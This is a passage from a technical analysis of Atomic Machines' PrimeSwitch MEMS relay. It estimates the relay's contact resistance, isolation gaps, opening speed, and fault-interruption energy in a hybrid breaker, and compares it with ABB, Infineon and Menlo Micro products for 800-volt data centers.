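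The other approach uses liquid metal. The inventors describe a tungsten contact with a shallow pocket in its surface. A metal layer covers the bottom of the pocket, and Galinstan, an alloy of gallium, indium and tin that is liquid at room temperature, sits on top of that layer. The liquid rises slightly above the rim, deforms when the other contact presses on it, and then regains its shape.

A liquid fills the gaps between two rough surfaces, so they can make a wide contact without a large force. Galinstan conducts about 17 times worse than copper, but a layer 20 microns thick over one square millimeter would add only about 6 micro-ohms. Without the liquid, tungsten would be a poor choice for low resistance because it is harder than copper and conducts less well. By Holm's formula, a single dry spot would need a force of roughly 200 newtons. Tungsten's advantage is its very high melting point,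 which helps it withstand arcs.

Gallium can damage many metals, and a drop of liquid metal that escapes could bridge an open gap. A related patent, granted in July 2025, describes one layer that resists the liquid metal and another that the liquid wets, or clings to. These layers are meant to keep the liquid in place without letting it damage the contact.

The relay patent, granted in November 2025, shows how such contacts could open and close. A fixed part, the stator, has three layers of magnetic metal with coils between them. A plunger in the middle carries a permanent magnet between two magnetic plates, and each plate sits in a gap between the stator's layers. A current in the coils magnetizes the layers, which attract or repel the magnet and move the plunger between its two positions. The plates and layers also serve as the electrical contacts, with either flexures or liquid metal on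 them.

A magnetic drive of this type could be much stronger than an electrostatic one. A magnetic field of 1 tesla, which good permanent magnets and iron can produce in a small gap, pulls with about 0.4 newtons per square millimeter. Producing the 5.7 newtons for a single copper contact would take about 14 square millimeters, a fifth of the package face.

But many relays have two contacts in series, because one moving piece bridges two fixed terminals. The international application for the liquid-metal contact is classified partly under bridging contacts. Two contacts in series could have at most 100 micro-ohms each. If each touched at a single copper spot, the two would need a total contact force of about 45 newtons. A magnet working at 1 tesla would need more area than the whole package face to produce that force. A bridging design would need something better than plain copper spots, such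 as the flexures or the liquid metal.

Atomic Machines named no engineers in its launch release, but the relay patent lists six inventors besides Holden: William Boettcher, Eric Meshot, Fabian Goericke, Gregory Ghahramani, Klaus Zietlow and James Stölken. The company's trademark filings support its account of when it chose the product. A May 2021 application already covered MEMS circuit breakers, and the company applied for the name PrimeSwitch in June 2026.

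None of the abstracts of the relay and contact patents mentions the PS-150 or names a filling gas. Inventors usually claim several versions of a design, and Atomic Machines may have changed its design since 2024. The patents show that its engineers had worked on the right problems, but not which contact or actuator is in the product.

### Staying put without power

Needing no holding power avoids a useful amount of heat. The 12-volt coil of Panasonic's 60-amp contactor draws 4.5 watts, which equals the calculated heat output of the whole PS-150 at 150 amps.

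Magnets and springs can both hold a relay in place without power. Atomic Machines has applied for a patent on an actuator with magnetic latching, in which a permanent magnet holds the plunger at either end and a pulse in the coils releases it. *Bistable Micro Relays*, by Li, Qiu and colleagues at MIT, describes a relay with a pair of flexible beams that rest in either of two shapes. Bistable micro-relays were therefore not new, but 150 amps is far above the MIT group's target, which was a few amps at a few hundred volts, with a switching time of milliseconds or less. Among larger relays, Kilovac offers a latching version of a 150-amp relay with contacts in vacuum.

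Latching has a disadvantage for safety equipment. When control power fails, a spring opens a normal contactor, but a bistable relay stays in its last position. A breaker that uses a bistable relay therefore needs a small store of energy, such as a charged capacitor, to open the relay after a power failure. The control circuit also needs a way to check the relay's position.

### How wide a gap does 1,500 volts need?

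Once the contacts are apart, the gas between them has to withstand the voltage. The gas always contains a few free electrons. The voltage speeds them up, they knock more electrons off gas molecules, and at a high enough voltage the electrons multiply until a spark forms. The German physicist Friedrich Paschen found in the 1880s that the sparking voltage depends on the gas pressure multiplied by the width of the gap. Engineers plot this relationship for each gas as a Paschen curve.

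For air at normal pressure, the curve gives a gap of about 220 microns for 1,500 volts. A gap of 100 microns would break down at about 850 volts, barely above the normal voltage of an 800-volt data center. These values apply to smooth, parallel surfaces. Sharp edges or traces of metal would require a wider gap.

The package is airtight, so the manufacturer can choose what to put inside it:

- Air at a little over twice normal pressure would hold 1,500 volts across 100 microns, because the electrons would collide sooner and gain less energy between collisions.
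- Sulfur hexafluoride, a gas common in high-voltage equipment, captures free electrons. At normal pressure it would reduce the gap to a little over 100 microns, but it is also a very strong greenhouse gas.
- A good vacuum has too few molecules for this kind of breakdown. The limit then comes from electrons that the electric field pulls out of the metal, and clean, smooth contacts might need only a few tens of microns. Arcing or rough wear could spoil the surface and lower the limit.

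A poor vacuum would insulate worse than air. As the pressure falls, breakdown over such gaps becomes easier, and it becomes harder again only once the gas is very thin. A slow leak could therefore ruin a vacuum relay's isolation without any visible change.

A bridging contact would help here because it opens two gaps at once. If they share the voltage equally, each has to withstand 750 volts, which takes about 80 microns of air at normal pressure. The moving part travels less than half as far as it would with a single gap, but the current has to cross two contacts when the relay is closed, which adds some contact resistance.

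Holden writes of "true galvanic isolation" at 1,500 volts but doesn't say whether the relay can hold that voltage for years or only for a short test. A permanent working voltage of 1,500 volts would be far more impressive than a test value. Panasonic tests its 450-volt contactor for one minute at 2,500 volts AC, more than five times its working voltage. If 1,500 volts is a similar test value for the PS-150, the margin over 800 volts is less than two to one.

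Atomic Machines' isolation figure also differs from the voltage at which a relay can interrupt a current, because it applies only after the contacts have opened. Littelfuse rates its 150-amp contactor at 900 volts, and that part has to break the arc itself.

Current can also creep across a dirty or damp surface between the package's terminals, so safety standards typically require several millimeters of insulating surface between them at 800 volts. On a part 9.5 millimeters across, this leaves little room for terminals wide enough to carry 150 amps and most of the heat. Designers could gain some room by coating the circuit board or covering the terminals with insulation.

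In one of the company's patent applications, from 2024, Zietlow, Holden and Terence Sauer describe a hybrid breaker in which a second relay, in series with the main one, provides the galvanic isolation. But Holden says that in PrimeSwitch the same metal contacts carry the current and provide the isolation. Either the relay has improved since then or the application covers a more cautious design.

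### Opening in 50 microseconds

A moving contact that starts from rest and accelerates steadily needs an acceleration of 2d/t² to cross a gap *d* in a time *t*. If the gap were 100 microns, crossing it in 50 microseconds would take an acceleration of 80,000 meters per second squared, about 8,000 times the acceleration of gravity, and the contact would reach 4 meters per second. For the 220 microns that air needs at normal pressure, the acceleration would be about 176,000 meters per second squared. These numbers are illustrations, since the real gap and motion are unknown.

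Small parts can reach such accelerations with modest forces, because force is mass times acceleration. A moving part of 10 milligrams would need 0.8 newtons. An iron disc 5 millimeters across and 1 millimeter thick, with a mass of about 150 milligrams, would need about 12 newtons. With the magnetic pull of 0.4 newtons per square millimeter, even this is possible in principle, but producing that force would take up a large share of the package. The moving part has to be as light as possible, but it also has to carry 150 amps if it forms part of the circuit.

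Shrinking every part of a magnetic relay by the same factor also cuts its opening time by that factor, if the magnetic field stays equally strong. A distributor lists the PD150XB57, a 150-amp relay from TE Connectivity, as measuring 63.5 by 63.5 by 116.8 millimeters. That is about 2,200 times the volume of the PS-150, or an average of about 13 times its size in each dimension. Scaling alone would cut an opening time of 10 milliseconds to about 0.8 milliseconds, which is still about 15 times as long as Atomic Machines claims. The rest of the reduction would have to come from a shorter stroke, lighter parts or a stronger push.

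The difficulty of the target also depends on what "opens" means. An engineer might start timing when the control signal arrives or when the contacts begin to move, and might stop when the contacts first part or when they reach the full gap. Holden writes that the relay opens "to 1,500 V" in 50 microseconds, which suggests that timing ends at the full gap. The starting point is less clear, and it matters because current takes time to build up in a coil, which adds to the time a real breaker takes to open.

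Under a constant force, the contacts separate slowly at first. Halfway through the 50 microseconds, the contacts in the 100-micron example would be only 25 microns apart, and a gap that size in air would withstand less than 400 volts. The semiconductors beside the relay have to keep the voltage low until the gap is wide enough. If the moving part hits the end of its travel at 4 meters per second, it may rebound and narrow the gap again, so a useful opening time has to include any bounce.

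### Is it a thousand times faster than a contactor?

The company's factor of about 1,000 assumes a contactor that takes 50 milliseconds to open. Panasonic guarantees that its 60-amp contactor takes no more than that to open or close, so a typical unit should be faster.

Other manufacturers give shorter times. Sinlinelec's *TE Connectivity Potter & Brumfield Relays* lists a 130-amp relay for 12-volt vehicle circuits that closes in 25 milliseconds and opens in 8. The PS-150 would open 160 times faster, though the relay works at a far lower voltage. A Rincon Power contactor is closer in rating, at 150 amps and 1,000 volts, and closes in 25 milliseconds according to DigiKey's *Contactor SPST-NO (DM) (1 Form X) 150 A 12VDC Coil Through Hole*. That is 500 times the PrimeSwitch figure, but it compares a closing time with an opening time.

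Closing and opening times often differ because different forces drive them. A contactor closes when its coil builds up a magnetic field and pulls a heavy part against a spring, and it opens when the control circuit cuts the coil current and the spring pushes the part back. The electronics around the coil can change these times considerably. Many circuits include a diode that protects the other components from a voltage spike when the coil switches off, but it also lets the coil current die away slowly, so the contacts open later. Panasonic specifies its opening time without such protection.

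"About 1,000 times" is therefore a fair comparison with the slowest opening time Panasonic allows, but "hundreds of times" would describe a wider range of contactors. Even a factor of 160 would be a very large improvement. The comparison counts only the time the contacts take to move, and a contactor needs more time to put out its arc.

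## How would a breaker built around PrimeSwitch stop a fault?

PrimeSwitch would need help to interrupt a fault at 800 volts. Its contacts would draw an arc as they parted, and the PS-150, at 3 millimeters thick, has no room for the wide gap needed to put the arc out. An Omron relay that breaks 150 amps by itself, in circuits of up to 1,500 volts, has a contact gap of 6 millimeters (James, 2026, *Omron Launches 1500 VDC Relay Series for EV Charging and ESS*).

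Atomic Machines therefore proposes a hybrid breaker, with semiconductors in parallel with the relay. In Holden's words, "the silicon interrupts, the metal carries and isolates, the breaker never arcs." Hybrid breakers predate this proposal. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS describes a research project, HybSchaDC2, that aims to extend the principle to 3,500 amps, and Diversified Technologies' *HYBRID MVDC CIRCUIT BREAKER OPENS UNDER FULL VOLTAGE AND CURRENT* (2026) announced a version for 5,000 to 20,000 volts. The new part of Atomic Machines' design would be contacts that open in 50 microseconds. Holden gives no figures for the semiconductors, so the calculations below use assumed values.

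### From short circuit to zero current

A hybrid breaker of this kind would stop a fault in seven steps:

1. A sensor measures the current, and a control circuit recognizes a fault.
2. The control circuit turns on the bypass, the transistors beside the relay. Nearly all the current stays in the relay, because its contacts have much less resistance.
3. A pulse through the relay's coils starts to move the contacts apart.
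4. Voltage builds up across the parting contacts and drives the current into the bypass. Engineers call this transfer commutation.
5. The transistors carry the whole fault current while the gap widens.
6. When the gap is wide enough to hold the voltage, the transistors turn off, usually in less than a microsecond.
7. The inductance of the wiring keeps the current flowing, now through a voltage clamp. This is typically a varistor, a ceramic part that conducts well only above a certain voltage. It opposes the supply with a higher voltage, which brings the current down to zero, and it turns the remaining energy into heat.

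A breaker can detect a short circuit quickly because the current rises much faster than in normal operation. If a rack on a 150-amp circuit goes from 30 percent of full power to 100 percent in a millisecond, its current rises by about 0.1 amps per microsecond. In the 800-volt short circuit described earlier, with 10 microhenries of inductance, it rises by 80 amps per microsecond. But a computer tray with empty capacitors can also cause a steep rise when someone plugs it in, and nearby power converters add electrical noise. A designer may therefore make the control circuit wait a few microseconds to confirm the fault.

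The breaker must also detect which way the current is flowing, because a healthy rack's capacitors can discharge backward into a fault elsewhere. A single power transistor normally blocks current in only one direction, so the bypass needs pairs of transistors facing opposite ways to stop current in both.

### How the contacts can part without an arc

An arc between metal contacts needs a minimum voltage, which depends mainly on the metal. It is about 12 volts for silver, 13 for copper and 15 for tungsten. If the bypass keeps the voltage across the contacts below this minimum until it carries all the current, no lasting arc can form.

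Turning on the bypass moves little current while the relay is closed, because at 150 amps the voltage across the relay is only 30 millivolts. A bypass with a resistance of 3 milliohms would take about 6 percent of the current, and some kinds of transistor would take almost none, because they need about a volt before they conduct. Most of the current moves only when the contacts start to separate. The last points of touching metal then shrink, heat up and melt, and the voltage across them rises from a fraction of a volt toward the arc limit, a narrow range in which the whole transfer has to happen.

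Stray inductance slows the transfer. The contacts and the bypass form a small metal loop, which resists changes in current. Suppose the arc limit is 12 volts and the transistors use up 4 of them, leaving 8 to drive the transfer. With 20 nanohenries (billionths of a henry) of stray inductance, the current in the bypass can rise by 400 amps per microsecond. The fault adds 80 amps per microsecond to the total current, so the current in the contacts falls by 320 amps per microsecond. At that rate, 150 amps would take about half a microsecond to move.

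With 100 nanohenries, the current in the bypass could rise by only 80 amps per microsecond, the same rate as the fault, so the contacts would never lose their current and an arc would form. About ten centimeters of ordinary wire has that much inductance, so the transistors have to be within a few centimeters of the relay, on short, wide conductors. The PS-150's small size is an advantage, because a fist-sized relay could have too much inductance in its own terminals.

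The contacts also have to start moving early. If the coils took 20 microseconds to build enough force, the current would already be 1,750 amps when the contacts parted. With 20 nanohenries of inductance, the transfer would then take over 5 microseconds, and the voltage across a bypass with more than about 7 milliohms of resistance would exceed 12 volts before the transfer was complete.

Another method is to divert the current from the contacts before they open. ABB did this in a hybrid breaker for high-voltage transmission lines in the early 2010s by adding a small semiconductor switch in series with the contacts. That switch turns off first and sends the current into the bypass. In normal operation, though, the current flows through the switch, so even a resistance of 1 milliohm would add 22 watts of heat at 150 amps, five times the heat that Atomic Machines' figures imply for the relay.

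A short arc wouldn't necessarily make the breaker fail. Its voltage would help drive the current into the bypass, and the arc would go out when the transfer was complete. At 15 volts and 1,750 amps, an arc lasting 5 microseconds would release roughly a tenth of a joule. But each arc would remove a little metal from the contacts and might leave some of it in the very narrow gap between them. Holden's "never arcs" is therefore mainly a claim about how long the contacts will last, and testing it would require repeated openings at fault current.

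### A fault of 4,150 amps

Suppose a circuit is carrying 150 amps at 800 volts when a short circuit leaves only 10 microhenries of inductance in the path. To begin with the best case, the breaker detects the fault at once and needs 50 microseconds before its transistors can turn off. The current reaches

150 + (80 × 50) = 4,150 amps

The resistance of the wiring has little effect on the current over such a short time. With 10 milliohms, a plausible value for cable of this length, the current would reach about 4,040 amps.

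The transistors then turn off, and a clamp holds the voltage across the breaker at 1,200 volts. The supply pushes with 800 volts and the clamp opposes it with 1,200, so a net 400 volts acts to reduce the current. Across 10 microhenries, this lowers it by 40 amps per microsecond:

4,150 ÷ 40 ≈ 104 microseconds

The current therefore reaches zero about 154 microseconds after the fault began. Its average during the clamping is 2,075 amps, so the clamp absorbs

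1,200 × 2,075 × 0.000104 ≈ 260 joules

Only 86 joules of this energy come from the magnetic field of the wiring. The supply provides the other two-thirds because it keeps delivering power until the current stops.

A higher clamping voltage would end the fault sooner and leave less energy to absorb. At 1,400 volts, the current would reach zero in 69 microseconds, and the clamp would absorb about 200 joules. But the open contacts also have to withstand this voltage, and Atomic Machines claims only 1,500 volts for them. The voltage also rises briefly above the clamping level when the transistors turn off. If they stop 4,150 amps in half a microsecond, 20 nanohenries of inductance between them and the clamp would add about 166 volts.

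Even limiting the voltage to 1,200 volts is hard for a varistor. A common type that can withstand 825 volts DC indefinitely lets the voltage rise to about 1,650 volts at 100 amps, and higher still at 4,150 amps. A designer could choose a varistor with a lower voltage rating if a second switch disconnected it soon after the fault, since the varistor has almost no voltage across it while the relay is closed.

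The transistors may be able to turn off before the relay's contacts have fully opened. If the voltage the gap can withstand grows in proportion to its width, and the contacts accelerate steadily, the gap could hold 1,200 volts after about 45 microseconds. Turning the transistors off then would lower the peak current by roughly 400 amps, but would leave no margin for the extra 166 volts.

### What detection delay adds

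Each microsecond of detection adds 80 amps to the peak. The energy grows faster, with the square of the current.

| Detection delay | Peak current | Fault begins to zero current | Energy in the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 microseconds | 4,150 A | 154 microseconds | 260 J |
| 5 microseconds | 4,550 A | 169 microseconds | 310 J |
| 20 microseconds | 5,750 A | 214 microseconds | 500 J |
| 50 microseconds | 8,150 A | 304 microseconds | 1,000 J |

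Detecting a severe fault within 5 microseconds is a realistic goal. The current would pass twice its normal level after about 2 microseconds, and the solid-state breaker that Yang and Tu simulated reacted 3 microseconds after the current passed that level. If the company's 50-microsecond figure excludes any coil delay, that delay would have the same effect as slower detection.

The inductance matters as much as the delay, so a designer may add some. Another 10 microhenries would lower the peak in the original example from 4,150 to 2,150 amps and nearly halve the energy. However, the coil would take up space and carry the full current all the time.

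### How small can the bypass be?

Holden writes that PrimeSwitch "economizes semiconductor power". This is easy to believe for steady heat, because the transistors carry no current in normal use. During the 50 microseconds of the example, a bypass with 3 milliohms would produce only about one joule of heat, which the transistors could absorb without a large heat sink.

The peak current is a much harder requirement. A silicon-carbide transistor rated for a steady 100 amps can typically carry short pulses of 250 to 400 amps. Above some limit, it stops acting like a small resistor and the voltage across it rises sharply, which can destroy it within microseconds and restart the arc. A peak of 4,150 amps would therefore require about 11 to 17 such transistors in parallel, or twice as many to stop current in both directions. They would also need to be rated for about 1,700 volts, since a 1,200-volt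 part would have no margin above the clamp voltage.

A breaker made only of semiconductors could turn off as soon as it detected the fault. With the same 5-microsecond delay, it would interrupt 550 amps and leave less than 5 joules for its clamp. The PrimeSwitch breaker would have to interrupt about eight times as much current and absorb nearly 70 times as much energy. The relay eliminates some of the transistors needed to keep steady losses low, as well as the cooling, but the remaining transistors have to handle a much larger pulse. The bypass could still be compact, but it would need more than a single small chip beside the relay unless the circuit had much more inductance than in this example.

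### The same fault with a contactor

A contactor used in place of PrimeSwitch might open in 5 milliseconds, which is quick for a contactor. The wiring's resistance would limit the current long before it reached the 400,000 amps that a steady rise of 80 amps per microsecond would produce in that time. With 10 milliohms of resistance and a supply that stayed at 800 volts, the current would level off near 80,000 amps. The clamp would have to absorb about 43 kilojoules, more than 160 times as much as with PrimeSwitch.

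A real data center would probably not sustain 80,000 amps on one branch. In the earlier example of a 10-millifarad capacitor, the current peaked at about 25,000 amps after half a millisecond. The contactor's bypass would have to carry that peak while its contacts were still closed or barely moving. By the time they were fully open, the capacitors would have discharged into the fault and the neighboring racks might have lost power.

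Extra inductance could hold the peak to 4,150 amps, but the circuit would need 1 millihenry, 100 times as much as before. The clamp would then absorb 26 kilojoules, and the coil would have to be large enough to store a third of that energy. The speed of the contacts matters so much in a hybrid breaker because the transistors, which can react in microseconds in either design, have to stay on until the contacts have opened.

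### Does the open breaker isolate?

The open relay leaves a physical gap, but the bypass and the clamp connect the two sides of the gap and leak a little current. The complete breaker therefore does not isolate the circuit, even though the relay alone can.

A leak of 10 milliamps raises the voltage on a 10-millifarad capacitor by one volt per second. If nothing drained the charge, equipment that a technician had switched off could approach 800 volts again in about 15 minutes. A damaged bypass is a greater danger, because power transistors often fail by conducting permanently. The full 800 volts would then reach the equipment through the bypass even when the relay's contacts are open.

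Breakers usually interrupt the remaining leakage current with another mechanical contact in series. ABB's high-voltage design has a separate disconnecting breaker that opens after the clamp has brought the current almost to zero. Because it only has to interrupt the leakage, it can be slow and doesn't need an arc chamber. ABB's *SACE Infinitus* lists "isolator" among the functions of a solid-state breaker for low-voltage DC systems. That product presumably includes a mechanical gap, as other complete solid-state breakers do.

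The second relay in Atomic Machines' 2024 patent application serves the same purpose. It would still be needed with a better main relay, because the leak is in the parallel path. Holden's thread doesn't mention a second contact or explain how the bypass is isolated.

The disconnecting contact could go in the main line or in the bypass branch. In the main line, it would disconnect everything, including the clamp, but it would carry the normal current all the time. If it were another PS-150, the heat at full load would double to about 9 watts. In the bypass branch, it would carry no current in normal use and so add no steady heat, but it would have to carry the fault current. At 4,150 amps, a contact with a resistance of 1 milliohm would have about 4 volts across it, which is enough to melt copper and would use up part of the voltage available for commutation. The clamp would also have to sit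 behind this contact, or it would still bridge the gap.

The second contact also changes how a technician checks that a circuit is safe to work on. If the isolating contact is in the bypass branch, both contacts have to be open, so the breaker would need to show the position of each one. The technician would still need to test for voltage.

### Moving a load to another supply

Holden also proposes PrimeSwitch for transfer switching but gives no details. A transfer switch moves a load from one power source to another, for example when the first one fails.

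The simplest method is to open one relay before closing the other, so that the load runs on its capacitors in between. Suppose a 100-kilowatt branch has 1 millifarad of capacitance and the changeover takes 100 microseconds. The voltage would drop by only about 12 volts. Contactors that needed 25 milliseconds to close would be too slow, because the capacitors would be empty after about 3 milliseconds. This calculation assumes that PrimeSwitch closes as fast as it opens, but Holden gives only the opening time.

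Closing the second relay before opening the first would avoid the interruption, but it would briefly join the two supplies. If their voltages differed by 10 volts and the path between them had a resistance of 10 milliohms, up to 1,000 amps could flow. A fault on one supply could also draw current from the healthy one. Because the relays are bistable, they hold their positions without power, so the control circuit has to keep the supplies from staying joined even if its own power fails halfway through a transfer.

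A normal transfer puts little stress on the bypass. If it opened 150 amps through the same 10 microhenries, the clamp would absorb about a third of a joule, compared with 260 joules in the fault. Transferring onto a circuit that is already shorted is harder, and makers of conventional transfer switches design for it. Digiworld's *Russelectric introduces advanced transfer switch systems for power transition management* describes switches with tungsten-tipped copper contacts, rated to close onto a fault and withstand it for three cycles of alternating current, or 50 milliseconds on the American grid.

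The PS-150 could not withstand a severe fault for anywhere near that long. By the earlier estimate, copper contacts with its resistance would start to melt at about 2,150 amps, which the current would reach about 27 microseconds after closing. Turning on the bypass transistors first offers a way to avoid this. They can test the circuit for a few microseconds and, if the current rises too steeply, turn off again before the metal contacts close. *BYPASS LINE INCLUDING A HYBRID CIRCUIT BREAKER* (2025), a patent text, uses a hybrid breaker for a related job, connecting a load directly to the incoming alternating current, around the converter that normally supplies it.

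### Adding a tray to a live rack

The hardest part of hot-swapping is charging a new tray's empty capacitors. If a relay connected 100 microfarads directly to 800 volts through 10 microhenries, the current would peak at about 2,500 amps after 50 microseconds. That surge could weld the contacts together and disturb the other trays.

A relay can't limit this surge because it is either open or closed. Something else has to charge the capacitors slowly, such as a resistor with its own small switch, or a transistor that the control circuit turns on only partway. Astrol, which makes solid-state breakers, includes a separate pre-charging module in its 750-amp breaker. The transistors in a PrimeSwitch bypass could pre-charge the capacitors only if the designer chose types that can survive being partly on, which heats them much more than normal switching does.

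PrimeSwitch would take over once the capacitors were charged. The voltage would then be nearly the same on both sides of its contacts, so they could close without a surge. The relay would also produce very little heat. At the 25 amps drawn by a 20-kilowatt tray, it would give off about an eighth of a watt, compared with about 6 watts for a transistor with a resistance of 10 milliohms. When the tray was removed, the relay and its bypass would have to stop the current before the connector's pins separated. A few milliseconds would be fast enough, as with the contactor in the tap can. For this use, low heat and small size are better reasons to choose PrimeSwitch than its speed.

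## How does PrimeSwitch compare with other ways to switch and protect power?

PrimeSwitch is a relay, so its 50-microsecond opening time covers only the movement of its contacts. Several competing products are complete breakers, and their published times run from the start of a fault until the breaker interrupts it. By the earlier calculation, a breaker built around the PS-150 that detected the fault in 5 microseconds would take about 169 microseconds to bring an 800-volt short circuit to zero current.

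Comparisons with older equipment are even less exact. Atomic Machines says its relay is about a thousand times faster than a conventional contactor. Menlo Micro makes the same claim for its MEMS switches compared with an ordinary relay. The Swiss electrical company ABB says in a brochure that its solid-state breaker clears faults 1,000 times faster than traditional breakers, but it wrote 100 times in an article on the same product. Each company chose its own baseline, so the multiples don't show which product is faster.

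### ABB's solid-state breaker

ABB's SACE Infinitus is the most established of the fast alternatives. ABB rates it for 2,500 amps at 1,000 volts DC and has installed the technology in ships, transport and industry. ABB names data centers as a market but doesn't list them among the breaker's current uses.

The breaker uses thyristors, which are semiconductor switches with low losses. A control signal can turn this type off as well as on. ABB's *One of a kind* (2022) explains that the company put a thyristor and a diode in series on a single silicon wafer so that the part also withstands reverse voltage. Two of these parts, facing opposite ways, let the breaker carry and interrupt current in both directions. When they turn off, a varistor absorbs the energy left in the circuit. A hybrid breaker also uses a varistor for this, but its contacts have to move first.

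ABB gave the interruption time as about 20 to 50 microseconds in 2022 and less than 25 in July 2026. It gave the later figure in connection with an externally verified environmental declaration, which covers the product's environmental impact over its lifetime and is no evidence of its speed. Outside bodies have examined the complete breaker, which has a certificate under IEC 60947-2, the international standard for low-voltage circuit breakers, and approvals from two ship classification societies, but the 25-microsecond figure is ABB's own.

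ABB had to develop current sensors that can follow a rise of up to 80 amps per microsecond, the same rate as in the earlier example of an 800-volt fault. A PrimeSwitch breaker would need equally fast sensors.

Suppose a breaker as fast as ABB's protected the 150-amp circuit in that example, and its semiconductors turned off 25 microseconds after the fault began. The current would peak at 2,150 amps. A 1,200-volt clamp would bring it to zero about 79 microseconds after the fault began and absorb roughly 70 joules. With PrimeSwitch and a 5-microsecond detection delay, the current would peak at 4,550 amps and the clamp would absorb 310 joules.

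PrimeSwitch would give off much less heat than ABB's Infinitus breaker. ABB says the Infinitus loses about 3 kilowatts at 2,500 amps, which implies a drop of 1.2 volts across the breaker. Based on Atomic Machines' resistance figure, 17 PS-150 relays sharing the same current equally would give off 74 watts. Adding a second set of relays in series, for isolation, would double that to 147 watts, about a twentieth of ABB's loss.

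The Infinitus needs liquid cooling. ABB uses cold plates made of aluminum nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat well but not electricity, so the coolant can be an ordinary mixture of water and glycol. The unit contains a mechanical switch that isolates the circuit for maintenance. ABB acknowledges that the breaker differs from conventional ones in cost and footprint, but its announcement gives no price or dimensions.

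ABB currently takes orders for a 2,500-amp version of the Infinitus. It could be used on the 1,250-amp feeders above a row of racks, but it is much too large for the 125-amp branches that PrimeSwitch would suit.

### What a transistor loses at 150 amps

A solid-state breaker for a single branch would more likely use silicon-carbide transistors. According to Fact.MR's *ABB's Sub-25-Microsecond Breaker Performance Highlights Faster DC Protection Shift* (2026), a press release from a market research firm, Infineon began production in June 2026 of a silicon-carbide transistor with a resistance as low as 1.6 milliohms. At 150 amps, one of them would give off

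150² × 0.0016 = 36 watts

One transistor's 36 watts is eight times the 4.5 watts calculated for the PS-150. Infineon rates the transistor for 750 volts, so an 800-volt breaker needs two in series, plus two more facing the other way to stop current in both directions. Together, the four have a resistance of 6.4 milliohms and give off 144 watts. The actual heat would be higher, because 1.6 milliohms is the lowest value for each transistor and the resistance rises as it heats up.

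Adding transistors in parallel reduces the heat. Two rows, or eight transistors, would give off 72 watts, and four rows would give off 36. Matching the PS-150's heat output would take 32 rows, or 128 transistors, so a designer would use far fewer and pay for cooling instead.

The 144 watts is only 0.12 percent of the 120 kilowatts that the circuit delivers. If all the power in a 1-gigawatt data center passed through one layer of such breakers, they would waste 1.2 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $840,000 a year, out of an electricity bill of roughly $700 million. PS-150s would waste about 38 kilowatts. Cooling is a stronger argument for PrimeSwitch than this saving, because each of the other breakers needs a heat sink, a fan or a coolant pipe to remove its 144 watts of heat.

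Power Integrations and Ideal Power, two American semiconductor companies, are trying to reduce these losses. Nine days after Atomic Machines' launch, they announced they were working together on a solid-state breaker for 800-volt AI data centers. Semiconductor Today's *Power Integrations and Ideal Power collaborate on efficient, always-on solid-state circuit breakers* reports that the companies have demonstrated a working prototype and are preparing a reference design, a circuit that equipment makers can adapt.

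Ideal Power contributes the B-TRAN, a semiconductor switch that controls current in both directions, so the breaker doesn't need a second device facing the other way. A chip from Power Integrations powers the sensors and controls from the 800-volt line, without a separate supply. A PrimeSwitch breaker would also need power for its controls.

The announcement gives no figures for power loss, current rating or interruption time. David Somo, Ideal Power's chief executive, concedes part of Atomic Machines' argument when he says that high power loss has historically disqualified semiconductor breakers. It won't be clear whether the B-TRAN design overcomes this problem until the companies publish measurements.

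### Menlo Micro's arrays of small switches

Menlo Micro is the competitor with the most similar technology, because it also replaces semiconductors with very small metal contacts. The company, which General Electric spun out in 2016, makes its switches on glass with standard chipmaking equipment. *New Circuit Breaker Technology Impresses US Navy* (Winning, 2025) describes a cell 50 microns square in which an electrostatic charge pulls down a beam to connect two contacts.

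Menlo Micro's *MM9200 Power Switch*, a preliminary product brief, lists a typical resistance of 6 milliohms for its 10-amp chip, and the 10 milliohms mentioned earlier is the maximum. The chip withstands at least 300 volts and switches in 5 to 10 microseconds. That is faster than PrimeSwitch, but at a much lower voltage and current. A complete relay built around the chip takes 30 microseconds to switch, according to Menlo's product page, which suggests how much time the surrounding electronics can add.

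To match the ratings of one PS-150, a designer would need 15 MM9200 chips in parallel for 150 amps and five such groups in series for 1,500 volts. The 75 chips would have a combined resistance of 2 milliohms and give off 45 watts, ten times as much heat as the PS-150. They would cover about 29 square centimeters, around 40 times the area of the PrimeSwitch package. The designer would also have to ensure that the five groups shared the voltage evenly.

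Most of that area is packaging and wiring. The 400 or so cells in each chip cover only 1 square millimeter in total, so the cells in all 75 chips would cover 75 square millimeters, almost exactly the area of the PS-150's face. Menlo could shrink such an array considerably by putting more cells in each package, but it would then have to remove 45 watts of heat from a smaller space unless it also lowered the resistance.

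Menlo lists the MM9200 for "cold switching", meaning that the contacts should open or close only when no current flows through them. Like PrimeSwitch, it needs other components to take over the current before it switches. It opens by itself when control power fails, whereas the PS-150 is bistable and stays in its last position.

The US Navy has been funding a larger system based on these switches. I-Connect007's *Menlo Microsystems Awarded Defense Innovation Unit Contract to Develop Advanced Circuit Breakers* describes the goal as a hybrid design for up to 1,000 volts and 10,000 amps, or 10 megawatts. In January 2026, Menlo Micro (2026) announced that a 1,000-volt, 500-amp panel had passed "hot switching" tests, in which the panel switches while current is flowing. Microchip Technology, Menlo's partner in the project, hosted the tests. In March, Menlo Micro (2026) added that the panel consists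 of four 125-amp modules and that this stage of the Navy program was complete.

In July, Electronic Design's *MEMS-Based Circuit-Breaker Modules Flourish in Navy Trials* (2026) reported successful field trials of the 1,000-volt, 125-amp modules. Menlo has switched loads at these ratings, which are very close to those NVIDIA wants for its branch breakers. Atomic Machines has published no comparable test of PrimeSwitch.

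The Menlo results have limits too. At 500 amps, each of the four modules carried only its normal rated current, but a short circuit can reach thousands of amps within microseconds. Menlo's two announcements don't give a fault current, interruption time or number of operations, and neither quotes anyone from the Navy. Around the time of the March announcement, Menlo's chief executive, Russ Garcia, said in an interview for Fierce Sensors' *Menlo Micro's MEMS Ideal Switch gets US Navy backing* that the work put the company in position for validation in 2027.

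Menlo's chief technology officer, Chris Keimel, told Fierce Sensors that the modules are about 1 inch square. If he meant the 125-amp modules, Menlo must have packed its switches more tightly than in the MM9200, because a 1,000-volt, 125-amp array would need 52 of those chips, which would cover about three times as much area. Keimel also said that Menlo had demonstrated protection systems for data center racks.

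### Eighteen billion cycles at Cenfire

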